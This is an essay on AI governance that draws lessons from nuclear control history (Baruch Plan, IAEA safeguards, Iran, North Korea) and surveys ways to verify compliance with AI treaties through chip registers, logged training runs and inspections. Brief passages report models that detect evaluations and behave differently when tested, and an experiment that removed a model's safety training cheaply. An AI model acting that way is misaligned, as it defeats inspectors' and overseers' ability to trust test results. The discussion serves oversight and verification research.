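States without a seat on the Security Council can speak at open debates, and elected members can represent their regions, as South Korea did when it put AI on the agenda in 2025. But states without a seat cannot vote, so they have little protection if the council decides to deny them advanced chips.

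A new body could do better by separating the tasks. All member states could agree on the thresholds and the list of permitted responses, and a small council could apply them in an emergency. Countries outside the council would then have helped write its rules. They would also want something in return for limiting their own AI development, such as access to safe models and a share of the inspector positions. The larger group would be slower to update the thresholds, which is a drawback in a field where tests go out of date within months.

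Diplomats on the Security Council would need a report from people who had seen the evidence before they could decide whether a training run had broken a limit. The Council's membership and voting rules would not give them the technical knowledge to judge this themselves. In nuclear matters, the International Atomic Energy Agency can supply such a report, because its governing board can refer a breach to the Council.

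## Nuclear control from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a state that broke the body's rules. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan, and in 1957 governments founded a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks how much nuclear material countries have, inspects the places that hold it and reports breaches, but it cannot punish anyone.

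### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, set up a committee to work out how the world could control atomic energy. His deputy, Dean Acheson, chaired it with David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the committee completed in March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls it the most detailed American proposal of the time.

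The consultants did not think inspectors alone could stop countries from making bombs. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, so an inspector would have to judge what the operator intended. The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the raw materials and carry out every activity with military uses. Countries could still do research and run power stations under its licence. Any national enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not need to prove what it was for.

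The authority would spread its facilities across several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the authority collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own soil. The United States would hand over its material and plants in stages, and would not have to stop making bombs before the authority existed. The report did not settle what would happen to the bombs the United States already had.

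It also depended on "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make the fuel hard to use in a weapon. Other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the report became public, and it has never worked as hoped. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the report, enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation, not immediate punishment.

### Baruch's plan and the Soviet reply

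President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts in a history for the Carnegie Endowment.

The authority Baruch proposed would own or manage only the activities that could threaten world security. Private companies would keep mining and refining, subject to licences or inspection. He also wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. If inspectors had found a secret enrichment plant in the Urals, the other members could have ordered sanctions or war against the Soviet Union, which had few allies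 on the Council.

Acheson, columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond with or without a Council vote, and that the only serious sanction was the threat of war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto made little strategic difference. Baruch had told the public that removing it was essential, which left him little room to compromise. But the critics' argument applies mainly to countries strong enough to respond on their own, since a weaker country that needs the Council's help has more to fear from a veto.

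The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of how far its research had advanced and of how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. The Americans could have learned what they wanted and then abandoned the process with little to lose. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto.

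Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal on 19 June. It would have banned the making and use of atomic weapons and required countries to destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would have organised the exchange of scientific information and checked compliance. National laws would have set the penalties, and the Council's permanent members would have kept their veto. Each side wanted the other to make the main concession first.

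In December 1946 ten of the commission's 12 members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Nobody could inspect Soviet territory without Soviet consent, so the abstentions amounted to a veto. According to the online essay *you need to know about the baruch plan*, talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

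### Whether agreement was ever possible

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have prevented it. After August 1945 Stalin committed himself to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep a weapon that seemed to give them diplomatic power, and they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and uranium to catch up soon.

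The two countries also faced an inspection problem that better diplomacy might not have solved. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown American generals where to bomb the Soviet Union, but limiting them to protect Soviet secrets would have left the Americans unsure whether a hidden programme existed.

Historians disagree about how sincere the offer was. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study from the early 1970s, calls the offer a serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's opposing view that Baruch designed it as propaganda. In their own view, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda by mid-1946.

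Historians also differ over what might have changed the outcome. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Some writers have wondered whether Roosevelt would have handled the Soviet Union better than Truman did, but Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

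The evidence that a deal was out of reach in 1946 seems strong, though historians have studied the Soviet side less than the American one. The evidence is weaker for 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before anyone had built one. Neither leader followed his advice, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the episode, some of them hopeful. An alarming technology and a sense of crisis can turn an idea that would normally seem naive into government policy, as happened within a year of Hiroshima. Scientists can shape that policy, although opponents may call them politically naive. Supporters will have different motives, and some may be hard-headed defenders of national interest, whose backing may be essential but can disappear when they have to compromise.

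The remaining lessons are more discouraging. Secrecy shapes the debate and can harm it, and public opinion is powerful but easily misled. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal, though the basic science was already public. Personal rivalry and domestic politics muddled policy. Even with a better process, a workable agreement would have been hard to reach. Negotiating is also risky, because it can reveal information and raise hopes that later collapse.

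Zaidi and Dafoe warn that AI differs from the bomb in important ways. Private companies lead its development, its accident risks are harder to picture than a destroyed city, and its military value may keep rising, whereas a nuclear power gains much less from additional warheads once it can retaliate after any attack. The problem of which side makes concessions first applies more directly to AI. A plan that opened Chinese data centres to inspectors while American companies went on training larger models would repeat Baruch's mistake.

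### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments gave up on international ownership and settled for inspection. They founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that countries did not use the agency's help for military purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, gave the agency much more to inspect.

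The treaty is a bargain between two groups of countries. The first is China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had all tested a bomb before 1967. They must not help others to get nuclear weapons and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no date by which they must give up their own. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection. In return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

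The treaty has 191 parties, according to tportal's *Svijet na rubu nuklearne utrke*, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are outside it. Russia and the United States still hold about 90 per cent of some 12,000 warheads. Countries without nuclear weapons often complain that the five recognised nuclear powers have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports one explanation of why this treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. In 1946, the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a scheme to preserve American dominance. By the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and both gained by keeping the bomb from everyone else without having to give up their own. If this explanation is right, the United States and China would find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous AI from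 other countries than on limiting their own.

### How a breach reaches the Security Council

The IAEA calls its system of checks "safeguards". In a country without nuclear weapons that belongs to the NPT, it works as follows:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it.
2. Operators record what enters and leaves each facility, measure their stock regularly and send reports.
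3. Inspectors compare the reports with what they find. They weigh material, take samples, and install seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved anything between visits.
4. If they find a breach, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states.
5. The Board calls on the country to put things right and can report it to the Security Council.
6. The Council decides whether to impose sanctions, and a permanent member can veto them.

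The Board decides most questions by a simple majority and no member has a veto, so it can declare a country in breach over the objections of a great power.

The accounting in the second and third steps uses a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 104 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong.

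The IAEA judges whether a gap matters using a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect that a country has diverted that much.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
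| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The detection goals depend on how long a country would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb. Spent fuel needs months of chemical processing and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment, so inspectors have more time. Plutonium metal might take only seven to ten days. A one-month goal can't guarantee a warning before then, so the system relies on the country's fear of being exposed afterwards.

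The sum is also less useful at very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants need to take frequent measurements and use cameras and seals to help detect removals that the measurements don't show.

Accounting can't reveal a facility that nobody has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which countries declare more of their nuclear activity and let inspectors visit other places, often at 24 hours' notice.

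IAEA inspectors can report a centrifuge but cannot switch it off, so *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain et al., 2026) overstates the agency's authority by comparing it to a veto over dangerous uses.

### Iran, from finding to sanctions

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran, which suspended enrichment for a time. Most of the IAEA's Board preferred to let the talks continue. After Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant in August 2005, the Board began the process that led to sanctions.

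| Date | What happened | Months since the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions | 0 |
| 4 February 2006 | The Board votes 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council | 4 |
| 29 March 2006 | The Council's president issues a statement calling on Iran to suspend enrichment | 6 |
| 31 July 2006 | Resolution 1696 demands suspension by the end of August | 10 |
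| 23 December 2006 | Resolution 1737 imposes the first binding sanctions, unanimously | 15 |

Inspectors caused little of this delay, so better monitoring would not have made the Council act much faster. Governments spent most of the 15 months negotiating with Iran and with one another, and Russia insisted on an exemption for the reactor it was building at Bushehr.

The delay was tolerable because Iran was still far from a bomb. In April 2006 it announced that it had enriched uranium to about 3.5 per cent with 164 centrifuges, whereas weapons generally use uranium enriched to around 90 per cent. The sanctions did not stop the programme. A 2015 agreement restricted it, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

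On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

A year later, inspectors still had not returned to the bombed sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in July 2026 that the highly enriched uranium was probably still there, because satellite images had shown no major movement, but he could not confirm this without an inspection. The IAEA had a formal right of access, but he accepted that access now depended on talks between Iran and the United States. The two countries had signed a memorandum that assigned the IAEA to monitor the material and allowed 60 days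 to negotiate a full agreement. The agency aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, but it had been unable to check this stock for more than twelve months.

According to tportal, Grossi had told *The Telegraph* in April 2026 that any deal between the two countries would be an illusion without verification. The war supports his view, since bombing can damage a plant without revealing how much uranium is left.

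An AI agreement would have to work faster than the Council did in 2006. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of task an AI system can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, if the leading models could do one-hour tasks when inspectors reported a breach, their successors could do tasks of about 13 hours when the first sanctions came 15 months later. METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would make the increase about fourfold.

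These figures give only a rough idea of the problem. METR estimates how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, a model can complete half the time. Many jobs require a far lower failure rate. Most of the tasks involve software, and METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so the newest models may not follow the trend. A model that handles tasks 13 times as long is not necessarily 13 times as dangerous. But even at the slower rate, the Council would be debating a model that the offender had already replaced. Automatic penalties, like the sanctions that returned in 2025, would save most of that time.

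### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not allow full inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Chemical samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, and in 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, which allows members to withdraw on three months' notice. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended.

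In January 2003 North Korea revived its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice. The IAEA Board reported the case to the Security Council the following month, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than a decade after inspectors had detected its false declaration.

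An AI treaty with a similar exit would let a country build up its data centres as a member and then leave. One possible remedy is to require a departing country to return or shut down the chips it bought under the treaty, though other members would still have to enforce this.

### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Others, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, took up the idea that year.

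Political leaders were still making the comparison in September 2026. Guterres told the General Assembly that AI's existential risks were comparable to those of nuclear weapons, according to the Russian outlet Realnoe Vremya. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a candidate to succeed him wanted similar rules for both technologies. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), the candidate, a diplomat, also warned that a third world war would involve AI. A call to treat AI like nuclear weapons leaves much undecided, since the NPT lets five countries keep their weapons and forbids them to the rest.

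Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers a more detailed design for an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance, and help countries share in the research and benefits. The agency would begin with modest tasks, such as comparing national tests and checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised, and might later inspect data centres. He notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

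A separate agreement would supply the incentive. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips, much as NPT members accept inspection in return for nuclear technology. The incentive would be strongest for countries that depend on imports. The agency would have little influence over the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, and its influence over China would shrink as China makes more of its own.

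Belfield answers three criticisms of the idea, including that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about the bomb in 1957. He replies that the leading governments already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that model tests will provide more evidence. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided some. But the United States rejected global governance at the Security Council two months later, so agreement about the danger does not guarantee support for a shared institution.

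Another criticism is that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or lock in a vault. Belfield answers that training a frontier model requires enormous quantities of chips and electricity, which only five to ten companies could afford. He expected the largest training runs to need about 5 gigawatts by 2030, roughly the output of the largest nuclear power plants. This is a good answer for training, as long as better models keep needing more compute. Belfield accepts that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his case.

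His answer is less convincing once a model exists. Training takes months, which gives inspectors time to notice, but copying the finished model may take only hours, and a thief who has the copy doesn't need the original data centre to retrain it. Hatz's review notes that nuclear control has no direct parallel to this danger. An agency for AI would have to concentrate on training and on guarding finished models, because it could rarely recover one that had leaked.

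Inspectors would also have difficulty testing the models themselves. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, a problem nuclear inspectors do not face when they measure plutonium. Rost argues that full access to a model would not solve this problem, because the inspector may not be able to interpret its internal workings.

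The last criticism is that the IAEA has failed and is therefore a poor model. Belfield replies that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspection probably helped, as did American promises to defend allies such as Japan and South Korea. As confidence in those promises weakens, both countries discuss more openly whether to build a bomb, and Grossi has warned that as many as 20 countries could move in that direction. The cases of Iran and North Korea suggest that the agency is much better at detecting violations than governments are at stopping them.

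Grossi doubts that his agency's approach would suit AI. In July 2026 he told RIA Novosti that he was "not a big supporter" of what some people call AI governance. He thought the field was too complex for anyone to manage developments in Russia, China and the United States together. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria and minimum guarantees from leading companies, which he compared to the IAEA's work with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. He also said that people must keep the final decision as AI develops.

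In its headline on the first of these reports, the agency described him as opposing global control of AI, which is stronger than the words it quoted. His comparison does not rule out inspection. The IAEA can work with Rosatom partly because governments have signed agreements that define the IAEA's role, and no such agreements cover AI companies. An AI agency that relied on companies' goodwill would have even less power than the IAEA had in Iran.

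Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them criticise copying the IAEA directly, for reasons including the speed of AI development, the role of private companies and the agency's own trouble with enforcement. Some favour a mixture of institutions, such as one body to assess the science and another to set standards. In one of the reviewed studies, Mauricio Baker is more optimistic about inspection, arguing that governments could make verification about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if they prepared the methods early and concentrated on hardware.

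Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, helps them see which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This defence is reasonable but limited. Hatz selected works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so their favourable view of the comparison is unsurprising, and the number of such works is little evidence of whether an AI agency would work.

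Some parts of nuclear control would transfer to AI with little change. Companies could declare their largest training runs, inspectors could check those declarations against records, and a board whose members have no veto could rule on violations. The IAEA's "significant quantity", which is eight kilograms for plutonium, is harder to copy because a limit on compute goes out of date, while that much plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970. An AI agency would also need something physical to count, most likely chips.

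## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Frontier models train on thousands of specialised chips, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, put the number of plants able to make such chips at fewer than two dozen worldwide. This makes chips a good thing to count, but a count shows only what their owner could do with them. The same chips can train a model to find new medicines or to write malicious software, and only the code and data differ. A verifier therefore also has to find out what the chips were used for.

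### Four claims to confirm

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, break the task into four claims:

1. The owner used its chips for the work it declared.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. No other large-scale work took place in the owner's known data centres.
4. The owner has no hidden data centres and no large, scattered stock of chips.

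"Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, which excludes most universities and all home computers. A determined government can choose the violation least likely to be caught, so a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the chance of catching such a government is closer to 30%.

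To check the fourth claim, a register could track each chip from the factory to its destruction, and inspectors could visit a random sample of owners. Sales controls alone are not enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 before the US Justice Department broke it up.

Electricity use and heat can also reveal a data centre, and infrared satellite images can show the heat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study shows how often they would raise a false alarm. Software that also examines network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training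 with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where users were not trying to disguise their work.

### The compute in a training run

Inspectors can compare a declared training run with the chips and time it should have needed. The compute for training a language model is roughly

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

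A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the scale of Meta's Llama 3 70B, needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At an average of 40 per cent of that rate, or 4 × 10¹⁴, 1,000 chips need about 180 days to perform 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Inspectors can use the same arithmetic in reverse to check an owner's declarations, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. If the owner of those chips declares work that fills only 100 of the 180 days, the owner has to explain the other 80, which could have supplied 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for something else. The method is imprecise, and an error of 10 per cent in the estimated speed of the chips leaves about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in doubt, twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

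### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls threefold each year, and a treaty bans training runs above 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model that needs twice that much would violate the treaty when it takes effect, but a year later a developer could legally train an equally capable one.

| Years since the treaty | Compute for the same model ability | Time on 1,000 chips | What a run at the limit would have needed in year 0 |
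|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 182 days | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 61 days | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 7.0 × 10²³ | 20 days | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10²³ | 7 days | 1.35 × 10²⁶ |

Threefold a year is a reasonable middle figure for how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or yearly reductions of 5.3 to 1.8 times. A tenfold reduction would take about 17 months at the fast end of that interval and almost four years at the slow end. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

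The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise this threshold to 10²⁶, since the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months and more and more models exceed the current limit. A threshold meant to single out the leading models does have to rise with their compute, but one meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, as in the treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted, has to fall as efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach that ability.

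Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to reset the compute limit. The panel could lower the limit when a model reached a given score on a broad set of ability tests with less compute than earlier models needed. They would not let test scores trigger a pause, because tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of.

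Lowering the compute limit as algorithms become more efficient keeps it meaningful but makes it harder to police. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would fall to about 1.9 × 10²³ after three years, which 1,000 chips can reach in five days. Baker and colleagues doubt that any scheme could hold back a particular AI ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to make sure governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Limits on chip production could give governments more time, but at a high cost.

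### Shavit's logged training runs

Shavit's paper gave later research a detailed design for checking what chips had done. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It then stores a hash of the copy, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the copy.
2. The developer keeps the copy, together with a record of the training run that includes the settings, the data in order and saved versions of the model.
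3. Inspectors pick chips at random from an international register, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. The developer produces the training record that matches each hash. Inspectors rerun a few short stretches of the training and see whether they get nearly the same model.
5. If the record is genuine, inspectors use it to check whether the run followed the rules, for example on total compute or types of data.

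Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for the example model. The chance that none of n randomly chosen chips was used in the run is about 0.99ⁿ, so checking 230 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that was. If better algorithms cut the number of chips in the run to a third, inspectors have to check about 690 for the same chance.

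Shavit considered a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number needed grows with the world's stock of chips.

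The fourth step is the least developed. It builds on a technique called proof-of-learning, and other researchers have fooled early versions of that technique with false records. Shavit left a provably secure method to future work, but he noted that inspectors have one advantage, because a developer must commit to a record before knowing which tests the inspectors will run. The design also misses older chips that lack the logging features, so a run that used only those chips could go undetected.

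### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of evidence, each of which could in principle support all four claims.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips that run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Flaws in the hardware are usually permanent |
| Network taps | Devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
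| Physical sensors | Readings such as power use, combined with reruns of declared work | Readings are imprecise, and reruns need computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who can see their employer's declarations and report false ones | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and cyber espionage | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

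Using several layers of verification can make a violation much more likely to be exposed. If three layers worked independently and each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it is 87.5 per cent. But the layers are only partly independent. A government that confined a project to a small, loyal group would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence at once.

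Security features in chips would give the clearest view of what the chips compute, but current versions are probably not secure enough to withstand a hostile government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features from Intel and AMD. Replacing 4 million H100s because of a serious flaw would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Taps and sensors avoid some of this risk because technicians can attach them to existing chips, though precise results might require a device for every chip.

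Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that the employer can't easily block contact. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a false declaration about such a model could be hard to keep secret. Fewer people will be able to spot one if AI takes over more of the research, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers began to do in 2026, although people will still have to build and maintain the data centres.

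Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. This is encouraging, but they relied on published research and 18 interviews, and the paper had not been formally peer reviewed. Many of the devices have yet to be built or shown to withstand an attack by a state's best engineers.

### What exists now and what would take years

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, but they show which tools already exist and which are still only hoped for.

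Inspectors could already visit data centres, measure their power use, study trade data and ask cloud companies for billing records. Three other methods need some engineering but no basic research: a chip register, identity checks on large cloud customers, and software that confirms a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

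The tools most needed for a treaty between rivals are less developed. They include meters built into chips to count operations, secure proof of how a developer trained a model, and sealed processors that monitor everything entering and leaving a chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also calls for research on tamper-proof hardware and for exercises in which experts try to defeat proposed schemes. A system in which several governments must jointly approve a training run before the chips will start is still only an idea.

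Ansari's main estimate of timing comes from Aarne and colleagues, who expect leading chip companies to need 18 months to 4 years to develop the on-chip features. They allow another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in late 2026, the features would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks it is possible to insist on such features because there are few advanced chip makers, but that this advantage could end between 2032 and 2036. Both ranges are rough, but they leave little room for delay. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading design, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware.

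An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on inspectors, power readings, registers and people. These are much better for checking compliance with a simple rule, such as a ban on clusters above a certain size, than with a rule about what data a developer may use.

### Cases that chip counts miss

Trained models are hard to track. In the usual 16-bit format, the example model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Shavit's design does not cover the spread of trained models. The largest models take up terabytes, so their developers have a better chance of noticing a theft. In future, encryption might ensure that a model runs only on monitored chips. Neither large size nor encryption helps with models that developers have already published, and Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than 2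 million public models by 2025.

Developers can also split a training run across many small clusters in different places. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the compute in the example, and it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier. Satellite images are of little use for detecting it. A whistleblower programme still works, as does a chip register, because it tracks chips wherever they are. Cloud companies could also pool their records so that inspectors can add up the parts of a run.

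A model can gain abilities after its main training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. For the example model, that is under two days on the same 1,000 chips. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training for less than $0.20. Models can also perform better if they use more compute on each answer. A limit on training compute does not cover any of this, so inspectors would have to retest models after changes and keep monitoring large-scale use.

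A secret state project is the most serious case, because the government that ought to help inspectors would be deceiving them. The project would still need chips, electricity, cooling equipment and staff. Baker and colleagues suggest combining chip records with satellite images, suppliers' documents and intelligence, any of which could justify an inspection. The evidence will often be ambiguous. They propose starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, then moving to closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the suspect cluster and partial penalties. To establish whether a government was behind a company's violation, a treaty could require governments to report violations on their territory. A government that should have known about a violation but didn't report it would then come under suspicion.

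Inspectors would also face the problem Rost raised, of models that behave differently when tested. They can check training records to confirm that they have the right model, but the records can't show how it will act outside tests. If inspectors could also examine, in confidence, a sample of real requests and answers, they could compare the model's behaviour in use with its behaviour in tests. They would probably still miss a dangerous response that occurs once in ten million answers. A full solution depends on technical research into why models behave as they do.

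### Inspection without giving away secrets

To check a training run, inspectors need to examine the model, the data and the code, which are also what a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal. The Baruch Plan faced a similar conflict between inspection and secrecy.

A computer could examine a developer's secret records and give inspectors only the result. Shavit proposed that the developer first hand over hashes of its records, which reveal almost nothing about them but would expose any later changes. The developer then loads the full records into a "trusted cluster", a group of computers with no outside connection. The computers check that the records match the hashes, rerun parts of the training and report whether the run complied.

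Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could both trust a site where one tests the other's AI model. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, so it knows the tests haven't been rigged. The developer's side controls the building, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals, so it knows that only the test answers get out. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, and the model in their example contains more than a trillion bits, so even a thousand answers would give away very little.

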